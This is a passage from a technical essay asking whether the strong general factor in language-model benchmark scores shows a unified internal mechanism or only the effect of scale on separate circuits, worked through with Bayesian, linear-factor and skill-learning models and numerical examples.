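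Some of the gaps were large. On a jigsaw task, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, while one with 30 billion scored 60%. Which of these is larger is debatable, because the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. But on the same task, a Molmo 2 model with 4 billion parameters scored 79% while one with 8 billion scored 59%, and both of these models use all their parameters for each token.

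A more common problem is that scale helps some abilities much more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in how well models recalled facts, but about 50% of the variance in their linguistic competence, which also improved less than half as fast. Kearns found a similar spread across 19 difficult tasks, with size explaining 52% of the variance on a task about humorous misspellings of names and 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying. These unequal effects are compatible with a positive manifold. If scale causes the general factor, tests that respond more strongly to scale should have higher loadings.

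Parameters and data may also matter to different degrees for different skills. Using hundreds of models and twelve benchmarks, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that mathematical reasoning, instruction following and common sense all improve with model size and training data. But the best way to divide compute between the two differs by skill. Two models with the same compute could therefore have different strengths, which a single number for scale would miss.

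The conclusion requires scale to improve scores on most of the tests, but not all. A task on which larger models do worse would correlate negatively with the others and break the positive manifold, but the rest of the battery would still have a general factor. Averages are also steadier than individual scores. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), the study whose 46 tasks Lourie and colleagues re-examined, found that average performance across many tasks was predictable, and left predictions for single tasks to later work. But published benchmark results may make the improvement look more general than it is. Developers have little reason to advertise a new model with a test on which it does no better than a smaller one, so such tests are probably less common in published results than among tasks in general.

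### Circuits in models of equal scale

The premise about models of equal scale is false if parameter count is the measure of scale. Kearns found an average rank correlation between tasks of 0.64, which fell only to 0.48 when he controlled for the logarithm of parameter count. A model that beats others of its size on one task therefore tends to beat them on other tasks.

Defenders of the argument can reply that parameter count is a poor measure of effective scale. Mertens and colleagues estimate that even with developer and release period held fixed, models at the 90th percentile turn compute into benchmark performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Cleaner data or better training methods may account for much of this gap.

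This reply could make the premise true by definition. Mertens and colleagues infer efficiency from the score, so a model that does better than its compute predicts counts as efficient. If effective scale means "whatever raises all the scores", no general factor would remain once it is held fixed. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure effective scale without using the test scores it is supposed to explain. Efficiency also seems to vary by subject. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold instead of 41-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had worked on mathematics in particular.

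Prediction error might be a better measure. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have matching capabilities when their prediction error is the same, even if they differ in size and architecture. If prediction error and training data determine most scores, then once both are known, the quality of one circuit should add little information about the quality of another. But a common pathway could produce the same result, since prediction error might measure the quality of that shared mechanism.

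Circuits can also affect one another directly. In a model of fixed size, they may compete for capacity, so that a better arithmetic circuit leaves less room for history. This lowers the correlations between tests, and the general factor still appears only if the effect of scale is stronger. Circuits may also improve one another, as in mutualism, which raises the correlations. In either case, the general factor would still not be good evidence for a unified mechanism.

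Evidence of competition is easy to misread. When Krakauer removed the first principal component from his five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But removing a component forces correlations down, whatever produced the scores. If k tests all correlate equally, removing the first component leaves every pair with a correlation of exactly

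−1/(k − 1)

which is −0.25 for five tests. An average of −0.24 is therefore about what one would expect without any competition. The unevenness of the remaining correlations, which run from −0.80 to 0.59, is more likely to mean something, though 19 models are few.

### Reading, instructions and overlapping circuits

Every test of a language model is given as text. The model has to read the question, follow the instructions and usually answer in a particular form. These shared demands seem to contradict the premise that different tests use different circuits.

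Studies have found a great deal of overlap between the circuits for different tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that every MLP block appeared in the circuit for every task it covered. (Each layer of the network has one MLP block, a group of artificial neurons that processes each token separately.) Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the components that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and switched off these circuits. With one method of finding circuits, switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

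The result changed when Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead of whole components. Removing a task's own circuit then reduced performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit did. The models had between 234 and 1,188 components but more than 229,000 neurons, so two tasks can depend on different neurons in the same MLP block, and removing the whole block would impair both. However, the neuron-level circuits are incomplete. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

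A component can also function differently in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They gave two models a prompt that contained several facts and an instruction to read one of them. They then altered each model's internal activity so that it read a different fact, without changing the written instruction. The same heads now responded to different facts and had different effects on later parts of the network. Finding a head in two circuits therefore does not establish that it has the same function in both.

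Reading and instruction following are harder to dismiss, because every test plausibly uses them in the same way. But as with colour vision in the matrix puzzle, they matter only to the extent that models differ in them. Nearly all leading models can read a multiple-choice question well enough to attempt it, so reading probably explains little of the difference between them. It may explain more in Ilić and Gignac's sample, where the smallest models had only about 100 million parameters. Some tests rely less on instruction following because they compare the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, so the model does not have to write in a required format.

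Taken literally, the premise is false, because tests of language models share some components. The argument still works with a weaker premise, that these shared components do not account for most of the differences between models. Whether the weaker premise is true is still an open question.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People can use this argument to support the modest conclusion that a strong general factor is no real evidence that models contain a unified internal mechanism, or the stronger conclusion that they contain no such mechanism.

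The modest conclusion follows if separate circuits would probably also have produced a strong factor. This requires that the models differ greatly in scale and that greater scale improves scores on most tests. Circuits in models of equal scale need not be independent, as long as competition between them does not cancel the effect of scale. The circuits do not actually have to be separate either, since the test scores only have to be about equally likely whether or not they are.

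The strong conclusion follows only if the premise that different tests use different circuits holds in full, at least for circuits whose quality matters. That premise is nearly the same claim as the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept the premise. Evidence for the premise would have to come from something other than the general factor.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, makes the difference precise. Let U be the hypothesis that models have a unified mechanism, S the hypothesis that scale acts on separate circuits, and F the observation of a strong general factor. If U and S are the only options,

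P(U | F) = P(F | U) P(U) / [P(F | U) P(U) + P(F | S) P(S)]

Suppose a unified mechanism would produce a strong factor with probability 0.95, and separate circuits would do so with probability 0.90. Someone who starts with even odds then arrives at

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.925

or about 51%. Someone who was already 80% confident in a unified mechanism would move to 81%. These inputs are only illustrative, but the result depends on their ratio, which is close to 1. A person who overlooks scale might give separate circuits a probability of only 0.30 of producing a strong factor, and would move from even odds to 76%. The evidence about scale matters because it raises that 0.30 towards 0.90.

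The absence of a strong factor would have been more informative than its presence. The probability of that absence is 0.05 under a unified mechanism and 0.10 under separate circuits, so observing it would have lowered the probability of a unified mechanism from 50% to 33%.

Finding the factor again in new samples adds little evidence. Ten independent findings would raise a 50% probability to 63%, but the findings are far from independent because leaderboards share many models and tests. Also, once scores have risen with scale in one sample, both hypotheses predict that they will do so in the next.

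The same calculation does not support the strong conclusion, because observing the factor makes a unified mechanism very slightly more likely. Anyone who denies that such a mechanism exists needs evidence that would be more probable without it.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI contrasts a deep world, where models have one underlying ability, with a contingent world, where they have many separate ones. In the contingent world, work on one ability does not improve the others, so scores rise together because developers put effort into many tasks. This effort is a second external cause, alongside scale.

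AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human go players, could only play go, as one would expect in the contingent world. Early large language models were closer to the deep world, because training on lightly filtered web text let them beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The argument from scale describes a third possibility, in which the abilities are separate but developers do not have to work on each one. Scale and effort are hard to tell apart in practice, because the companies that can afford the largest training runs can also afford to collect special data for mathematics, coding and everything else. Comparing models with equal compute would not remove the effect of this extra work, so the remaining correlations could come from some developers trying harder on every task.

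Mertens and colleagues found that developers account for 14% to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on the sample. Broad effort and better engineering are both possible reasons, and a result from one benchmark cannot show whether a developer's advantage extends to others. Epoch AI found a small second component in its data that mostly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, and regards it as weak evidence for the contingent world. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, but notes that such training might also improve other abilities.

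Future progress depends on which of the three possibilities is true. In the contingent world, models keep getting better at everything only while developers keep funding each improvement. In the deep world, a single improvement is enough to make models better at everything. If scale acts on separate circuits, one larger training run can improve many abilities, but only those its data exercises.

Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has seen in training and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. The scores should follow it in the deep world but not in the contingent world, because no developer has worked on the task. However, they could also follow it if scale acts on separate circuits, provided that ordinary training text contains enough relevant material. The test could therefore count against the contingent world without distinguishing scale from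 a unified mechanism. It is also hard to carry out, because outsiders do not know what was in the training data and so cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for a model, and because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

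## A linear model of scale with worked numbers

A few equations show how strong a general factor scale can produce by itself, and what a unified mechanism would change. They start from covariance, the average product of two scores' distances from their means. (Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation.) For any two tests X and Y, with S standing for scale, the law of total covariance states that

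cov(X, Y) = cov(E[X | S], E[Y | S]) + E[cov(X, Y | S)]

E[X | S] is the average score on X among models of scale S. The first term is the part of the covariance due to scale, which is large if the average scores on both tests rise as models get bigger. The second term is the average covariance among models of the same scale.

In the earlier example of small and large models, half of all the models passed each test and 34% passed both, so the covariance was 0.34 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09. The pass rates of the two groups, 20% and 80%, are 0.3 below and 0.3 above the overall rate, so the first term is 0.3², or 0.09, and the second is zero. Now suppose that 10% of the small models pass both tests instead of 4%, and 70% of the large ones instead of 64%. The covariance rises to 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Scale still contributes 0.09. The other 0.06 comes from within each size group, where models that pass one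 test are now more likely to pass the other.

The law holds for any scores with finite variance, whatever caused them. If the pathways are independent and the scores have no other common cause, the second term is zero.

### Ten tests that depend on scale

The simplest model with independent pathways gives test j the score

X_j = bS + e_j

S is now the logarithm of effective scale, standardised to a variance of 1. The number b is the effect of scale on each test score, and e_j is everything that affects test j alone. The e terms are independent of S and of one another. If b is 0.8 and each e_j has a variance of 0.36, each test has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and scale accounts for 64% of it.

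Two tests have only S in common, so their covariance is b², or 0.64, which is also their correlation because both variances are 1. For ten such tests, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.64)/10, or 67.6%, of the variance. A latent factor would have loadings of 0.8 and explain 64%, close to the 65.6% that Ilić and Gignac found for their general factor. The equation has no term for a general ability. The ten circuits could even be in ten separate networks, as long as every network grew with the budget.

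If tests respond differently to scale, tests j and k correlate at b_j b_k. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, model size explained 81% of the variance in factual recall and 50% in linguistic competence. If size were their only common cause, the two would correlate at √(0.81 × 0.50), again 0.64.

Equal coefficients are a reasonable first approximation for tests of ability, but not for every benchmark. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. Safety benchmarks often correlated weakly, even when their creators meant them to measure the same concept.

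### Restriction of range

If v is the variance of S in a sample, the correlation between two tests is

r = 0.64v / (0.64v + 0.36)

Suppose an analyst keeps only models of similar scale, so that v falls from 1 to 0.25. The covariance falls to 0.16 and each test's variance falls to 0.52. The correlation is then 0.16/0.52, or 0.31, and the first component's share drops to about 38%, although every circuit works as it did before.

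Reducing the variance of log compute to a quarter halves its standard deviation. In the sample of Mertens and colleagues, the 95th percentile of compute was 1,321 times the 5th. Halving the standard deviation of log compute would reduce this ratio to √1,321, or about 36. The general factor can therefore be much weaker in a sample where compute still varies 36-fold.

Psychometricians call this effect restriction of range. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) discusses it for aptitude tests, which the armed forces can compare with job performance only for the people they accepted. In a simulated population, a test and later performance correlate at 0.60. Keeping only the top half of people on a third variable closely related to the test lowers the correlation to 0.414. Keeping only the top half on performance lowers it to 0.412.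 A leaderboard that lists only the best models makes a similar selection.

Karl Pearson published a correction for such selection in 1903. For two tests and selection on scale, it is

R = [r + r_XS r_YS (k − 1)] / √{[1 + r_XS² (k − 1)][1 + r_YS² (k − 1)]}

Here r, r_XS and r_YS are correlations in the selected sample, and k is the variance of scale in the full population divided by its variance in the sample. In the example, r is 0.31, each test's squared correlation with scale is also 0.31, and k is 4. The corrected correlation is then (0.31 + 3 × 0.31)/(1 + 3 × 0.31) = 0.64, which matches the original value.

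Dunbar and Linn point out that Pearson's correction does the reverse of a partial correlation. A partial correlation removes the variation associated with scale, which is the same as shrinking v to zero. Pearson's correction assumes linear relationships and constant error variance, and it requires data on the variable used for selection. When Dunbar and Linn substituted the aptitude test for the true selection variable, they recovered a correlation of 0.540 instead of 0.60.

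In small samples, restriction of range is hard to distinguish from other problems. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) compared the sizes of 17 models with the marks humans gave their literary and linguistic analyses. Larger models gave fewer answers that earned no credit (rank correlation −0.69). Without three proprietary models whose sizes are undisclosed, none of the correlations with size was statistically significant. Removing these models may have narrowed the range of scale, but their estimated sizes may also have been wrong, and a sample of 14 models is small.

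*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluator* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to compare benchmarks on at least ten models of varying performance, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are included. Even with the fifteen models in that study, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.27. In samples of fifteen, a drop from 0.64 to 0.31 could easily be due to chance.

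### Adding a shared mechanism

The rival model, with a common pathway, puts a shared mechanism of quality G between scale and the tests:

X_j = bG + e_j

G = aS + u

The term u is the part of the mechanism's quality that scale does not cause. It might come from a lucky training run, or from a design choice that helps this particular mechanism. Let u be independent of S, and let G have a variance of 1, so that a² and the variance of u sum to 1. If b and the error variance stay the same, the tests again correlate at 0.64 and the first component again takes 67.6% of the variance, whatever the value of a. We therefore cannot tell from the correlations across all AI models which linear model is correct.

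If u is zero, then a equals 1 and G equals S. The rival equation becomes X_j = bS + e_j, which is also the equation for independent pathways, so no number of test scores could distinguish the two models.

If u is not zero, the shared mechanism still varies among models of equal scale, with a variance of 1 − a². Two tests then have a residual correlation of

b²(1 − a²) / [b²(1 − a²) + 0.36]

When scale causes half of the variance in G, the residual correlation after controlling for scale is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, whereas independent pathways give zero. A statistical test for a shared mechanism therefore has to detect u, the part of G that scale does not cause. This can be difficult even if the mechanism is real, because the residual correlation is only 0.08 when scale causes 95% of the variance in G.

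Kearns fitted a version of the rival model with five capabilities instead of one mechanism. In this model, the logarithm of parameter count affects each capability, and the capabilities plus error determine the test scores. Kearns cautions that the model describes observations and cannot establish what causes them.

Other structures can produce the same correlations. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (VanderWeele and Batty, 2023) shows that two factors can look like one if they affect each other over time. Suppose two mechanisms start at independent levels that vary equally across models. At each stage of training, each mechanism's new level is 80% of its own old level plus 20% of the other's. Their sum stays constant while their difference shrinks to 60% of its previous size each time, so they correlate at 0.77 after two stages and 0.99 after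 five. An analyst who saw only the final scores would find a single factor.

The proof assumes that outside disturbances fade over time, which may not be true of a training run. VanderWeele and Batty apply the result to anxiety and depression, which can each make the other more likely. Some psychologists have taken a single strong factor as evidence that questionnaires for the two measure one general kind of distress.

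### Poor measures of scale

In place of effective scale, analysts have to use a measure such as parameter count or training compute. Let ρ be the share of the variance in effective scale that this measure captures. Models with the same measured scale still differ in effective scale, with a variance of 1 − ρ, and these differences move all their scores together. With independent pathways, the residual correlation is then

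b²(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρb²)

If the measure captures half the variance, this is 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, the same value as with a common pathway. The formulas are identical except that ρ replaces a², so the part of effective scale that the measure misses has the same effect as u. The result is also close to the 0.48 Kearns found after controlling for parameter count.

The table gives the correlation between two tests under each set of assumptions. In the middle column, the analyst has chosen models so that measured scale has a quarter of its original variance.

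| Assumptions | All models | Narrower range of measured scale | Equal measured scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pathways, perfect measure | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Common pathway, perfect measure, u is zero | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Common pathway, perfect measure, u is half the variance in G | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Independent pathways, measure captures half of effective scale | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

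Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. Hot days increase both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, and in simulated data for 120 days the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's noisy ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, a statistically significant false association remained after controlling for the noisy ratings.

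Larger samples make this worse, because they reduce random variation in the estimate but not the bias. If the 4,395 models that Kearns analysed were independent, a residual correlation of 0.05 would be more than three standard errors from zero. Even a measure that captured 97% of the variance in effective scale would leave a correlation that large.

If only the measure of scale improves, the false correlation falls steadily. In the example, it falls from 0.47 when the measure captures half the variance to 0.26 at 80% and 0.15 at 90%. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false associations were most common when measures were moderately reliable, which suggests that a slightly better measure of scale could do harm. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) traces that pattern to an assumption that the control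 variable, here scale, and the variable of interest are equally unreliable.

Compute is an imperfect measure of scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On most tasks, their scores fell on different curves when plotted against compute, and prediction error on text tracked performance more closely.

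Combining several measures may not be enough either. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on a task that requires tracking someone's mistaken belief. Parameter count, training tokens and instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variance in accuracy. If effective scale explained 64%, these measures would capture 0.44/0.64, or 69%, of the variance in effective scale, and independent pathways would leave a residual correlation of 0.36. But scale might matter less for this task, in which case the measures could capture effective scale almost perfectly. Results from one task cannot distinguish these possibilities.

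### A second external cause

Even a perfect measure of scale leaves a residual correlation if the tests have another external cause. Let Q be the quality of the training data, standardised and independent of scale:

X_j = bS + cQ + e_j

Here S stands for resources such as compute, with no adjustment for data quality. If b² and c² are both 0.32 and the error variance is 0.36, the tests correlate at 0.64 across all AI models and at 0.32/0.68, or 0.47, among AI models of equal scale. The linear model contains no shared mechanism, so the remaining correlation comes from data quality, an external cause that the analyst did not measure. If data quality counts as part of effective scale, the same situation can be described as a poor measure of scale.

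Data quality and similar causes often differ between model families, which are sets of models that a developer builds in much the same way at several sizes. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) notes that pooling families mixes the effect of parameter count with those of training data, architecture and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), so it repeated its analysis within two families. Comparisons within a family keep many other causes nearly constant, but they rest on few models. In Gemma-3, size correlated at 0.90 with how closely a model's internal activity matched human brain activity. In Qwen2.5, the correlation was 0.89, but it depended heavily on the two largest of the family's six models.

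Another approach is to estimate the differences between families. As Kearns describes it, Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own conversion from compute to capabilities:

s = t log C + v

Here s is a list of a model's capabilities, C is its training compute, and t and v are lists of numbers that all models in a family share. (This v is unrelated to the variance of scale above.) A family with higher values of v does better at any given amount of compute, but cleaner data or a better shared mechanism could each raise v. A second measurable external variable gives researchers more evidence, because a pure common pathway limits how that variable's effects can differ between tests.

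### Ceilings, floors, thresholds and near-copies

In the linear model, scores can rise without limit, but real tests have a maximum score. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared language models as starting points for reward models, which grade the answers of other models. All of them scored between 90% and 95% in the chat category, so their scores there correlated only weakly with other benchmarks.

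Tests also have floors. Guessing gives a score of about 50% on a test with two options, so all models too small to understand the questions score about the same. The tests that Kearns used had between 2 and 19 options. Kearns related score to size with the curve

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(log n − β)])

where n is the parameter count, c is the score from guessing, and α is the steepness of the curve. At log n = β, the score is halfway between guessing and perfect.

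Transforming the scores to straighten these curves can change the factors. Of the five factors that Kearns estimated from untransformed scores, the largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests had in common. After such a transformation, the three largest accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, even without parameter count in the analysis. Analysts can divide variance between factors in several ways that fit equally well, so these shares don't show how many abilities there are. But they do suggest that the dominance of one factor depends partly on whether the scores are transformed.

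Another problem is that models may pass some tests only above a threshold of scale. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), a model with 3 billion parameters stayed at chance on several tasks throughout training, while models with 7 and 13 billion eventually rose above it. Suppose four models have scales of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only the largest passes test A, and all but the smallest pass test B. Scale completely determines both results, yet they correlate at only 0.33. An analyst who controls for scale with a straight line would find a residual correlation of −0.67 and could mistake it for competition between circuits. If both tests had the same threshold, the residual correlation would be 1, which could look like a shared mechanism.

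Fitting a separate curve to each test reduces this problem if the thresholds are similar across models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) gives some evidence that they are. During training, different models reached 80% accuracy on tasks in a similar order, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 between a model called Amber and the OLMo-2 family. The order was consistent only for a fixed level of accuracy, not for a level relative to each model's best score.

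Near-copies of one base model have almost the same e terms, so chance agreement between those terms can look like a residual correlation. Near-copies can also restrict the range of scale if most come from a few base models of similar size. Ilić and Gignac filtered out many near-copies, whereas Kearns kept every model with complete results.

Desai and colleagues account for related models by resampling whole families when they estimate uncertainty. Their 53 models come from 31 families. If the models in each family were exact copies, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.18 instead of 0.14. If 4,395 leaderboard entries were copies of only 100 base models, in equal numbers, the standard error would be 0.10 instead of 0.015. A residual correlation of 0.05 could then easily arise by chance, but one of 0.47 could not.

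## Models in which separate skills are learned as capacity grows

The linear model assumes that scale raises every score but does not explain why. Several theories of how neural networks learn explain this by proposing that a larger network with more training has room and time to learn more separate skills. The theories differ on whether learning one skill helps or hinders learning another, and therefore on which correlations remain among models of equal scale.

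### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta, and that each unit is either learned or not. One unit might retrieve a fact, and another might carry out an algorithm. Some units are useful far more often than others. For example, a rule for closing quotation marks helps on almost every page of a novel, while the date of an obscure treaty rarely does. If a well-trained network learns the most useful units first, its performance depends only on how many it has learned.

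The difficulty is that the error of real networks falls smoothly with scale, although each unit arrives all at once. The model resolves this by assuming that the use of units follows a power law. The unit of rank k is needed for a share p_k of all predictions:

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The constant α is positive. Dividing by ζ(α+1), the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all ranks k, makes the shares add up to 1. If α is 1, the second unit is needed a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often.

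Suppose each prediction needs exactly one unit, and learning that unit lowers the average error on those predictions from b to a. A network that has learned the first n units then has an average error of

L_n = a Σ_{k≤n} p_k + b Σ_{k>n} p_k = a + (b − a) Σ_{k>n} p_k

The last sum is the share of predictions that need a unit the network lacks. For large n, an integral approximates it well. The integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

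L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^(−α) / [α ζ(α+1)]

The avoidable error, L_n − a, is therefore a power law in the number of units. It looks smooth because it averages over many small jumps.

The number of units a network learns, n, also depends on its parameters and data. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count, and the avoidable error falls with exponent α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a unit only if at least τ training examples use it. With D examples, the unit of rank n appears about D p_n times, so the last unit learned satisfies D p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the avoidable error falls with exponent α/(α+1). If α is 0.4, ten times as many parameters reduce the avoidable error to 40% of its previous value, while ten times as much data reduce it only to 52%, because each additional unit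 is rarer in the data.

### The multitask sparse parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on artificial data whose units they knew. The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of only a few positions in the string, and the network has to learn which positions those are.

The experiment combined 500 such problems. Each input began with 500 control bits, only one of which was switched on, to identify the problem. The next 100 bits were random task bits, three of which determined the answer. If problem 2 used positions 4, 19 and 77, and these contained 1, 0 and 1, the answer was 0. Each problem had its own randomly chosen positions, so finding the positions for one problem did not help in finding those for another. The problems' frequencies followed the power law with α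 = 0.4, so the most common problem appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer, varying its width from 10 to 500 neurons and the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million. On any one problem, the error stayed high until the network or dataset reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. Networks learned the problems roughly in order from most to least common, and the average error over all problems fell approximately as a power law. The results for network width were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which problems a network learned.

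The experiment shows that a smooth scaling law can arise from sudden, separate steps. It gives no evidence that ordinary text has the same structure, because Michaud and colleagues designed the data to fit the theory.

### A general factor without shared units

Suppose there are 1,000 units, and networks learn them in order from most to least used. Test A has one question for each odd-ranked unit, and test B has one for each even-ranked unit. A network that has learned the first 100 units can answer 50 of the 500 questions on each test, so it scores 10% on both. A network that has learned 300 units scores 30% on both, and one that has learned 900 scores 90% on both.

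The tests correlate perfectly, although they share no units. Ten tests that each used every tenth unit would also correlate perfectly, and their first principal component would explain all of the variance. Holding the number of units fixed leaves no variation in the scores, just as in the linear model when scale completely determines a shared mechanism. Test scores therefore cannot show whether the units are separate.

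The perfect correlation depends on both tests covering common and rare units equally. If test A used ranks 1 to 500 and test B used ranks 501 to 1,000, the three models would score 20%, 60% and 100% on A, and 0%, 0% and 80% on B. The correlation would fall to 0.87.

Learning the units in a common order matters less. Suppose each model learns them in its own random order. Among models that have learned 300 units, scores on the original odd and even tests would each have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points. Scores differ much more between models with 100, 300 and 900 units, so the correlation across a group with equal numbers of each size would still be 0.998. Among models with exactly 300 units, however, the correlation would be −1, because a model that has learned one more odd unit has learned one fewer even unit.

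### Competition for a limited capacity

The same reversal can occur when skills improve gradually. Let C be a model's total capacity, which it divides among ten skills. Skill j receives a share w_j, and its level is

log(C w_j) = log C + log w_j

The shares add up to 1, so a model with a larger share for one skill has less capacity left for the other nine. Let the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for random proportions, with parameter 5. Each share then averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. Let log C be independent of the shares and have a variance of 2.25 across models.

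One way to generate such shares is to draw ten independent numbers g_j from a gamma distribution with shape 5 and divide each by their sum G, so that w_j = g_j/G. The logarithm of a gamma variable with whole-number shape m has the variance

1/m² + 1/(m + 1)² + 1/(m + 2)² + …

For each g_j this is 0.2213. The sum G is also a gamma variable, with shape 50, so the variance of its logarithm is 0.0202. Gamma variables have the convenient property that their sum is independent of the shares. Since log g_j = log w_j + log G, the variances on the right add up to the variance on the left:

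var(log w_j) = 0.2213 − 0.0202 = 0.2011

Any two of the g_j are independent, so their logarithms have a covariance of zero. This covariance is also the sum of cov(log w_i, log w_j) and var(log G), which means that

cov(log w_i, log w_j) = −0.0202

Among models of equal capacity, two skills therefore correlate at −0.0202/0.2011, or about −0.10. Across all models, differences in capacity add 2.25 to both the covariance and the variance:

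r = (2.25 − 0.0202) / (2.25 + 0.2011) = 2.2298 / 2.4511 ≈ 0.91

The table shows how the result depends on how much capacity varies. The second column gives the factor by which capacity increases when log C rises by one standard deviation.

| Variance of log C | Factor per standard deviation | Correlation between two skills | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 10% |
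| 0.25 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 56% |
| 2.25 | 4.48 | 0.91 | 92% |

A standard deviation of about 15% in capacity cancels the effect of competition, and a larger one produces a positive manifold. Even severe competition can go undetected in a broad sample. For example, with only two skills and the same Dirichlet parameter, the correlation is −0.91 among models of equal capacity and 0.91 across all models.

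To detect this competition, researchers would have to measure capacity independently of the test scores. Removing the first principal component from the scores is not enough, because that can make the remaining correlations negative even if skills don't compete.

Random shares are a simplification, because training allocates capacity to whatever reduces error most. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares a fully trained model to someone packing a knapsack with the items that have the most value per kilogram. When a developer mixes ordinary web text with fact-dense text, the facts in the fact-dense text become worth storing only once the model's capacity, or the proportion of that text, passes a threshold. On this account, a larger model can add skills without giving up old ones. Competition between skills for capacity would mostly cause differences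 between models of the same size trained on different mixtures of text.

### The Geometry, Resource and Domino models

Skills can also compete for progress during training. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity problems, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The rare problem took only about twice as long to learn, rather than about ten times as long as they had expected, and rapid progress on it began just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect and built three models of decreasing complexity to explain it.

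The Geometry model treats training as movement through a space with one dimension for each parameter. Skill i has its own direction, t_i, and its level is the distance that the network has moved in that direction:

s_i = (θ − θ₀) · t_i

Here θ is the list of current parameters and θ₀ is the list of their starting values. Training reduces a total error such as Σ p_i(1 − s_i)², where p_i is the frequency of skill i. If there are at least as many dimensions as skills, the skills' directions can be at right angles, in which case moving along one doesn't change the other skills.

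If there are more skills than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Two skills help each other if their directions partly agree and interfere if their directions partly oppose. In simulations with 10 dimensions and up to 100 skills, some skills never improved and others became worse than random guessing. A network that is small relative to what it has to learn therefore cannot have fully independent skills. But overlap between random directions helps about as often as it hinders, so it would not by itself give all tests a positive residual correlation.

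Skills at right angles can still affect each other through the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the parameters. One simple rule moves every parameter by a fixed amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of the total error signal. If a common skill contributes +0.9 to this signal and a rare skill contributes −0.1, the total is +0.8, and the parameter moves as if the rare skill did not exist. The rare skill starts to matter once the network has learned the common one and the common skill's signal has faded. Under plain gradient descent, the two contributions add instead, and each skill improves at its own rate. Adam, a widely used optimizer, behaves in a way that is between these two rules.

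The Resource model replaces these details with a competition for a limited rate of learning. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀)

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ represents wasted effort. Common skills that the network has barely begun to learn improve fastest. The denominator is the same for every skill, so log u_i falls at a rate proportional to p_i. Every skill therefore follows

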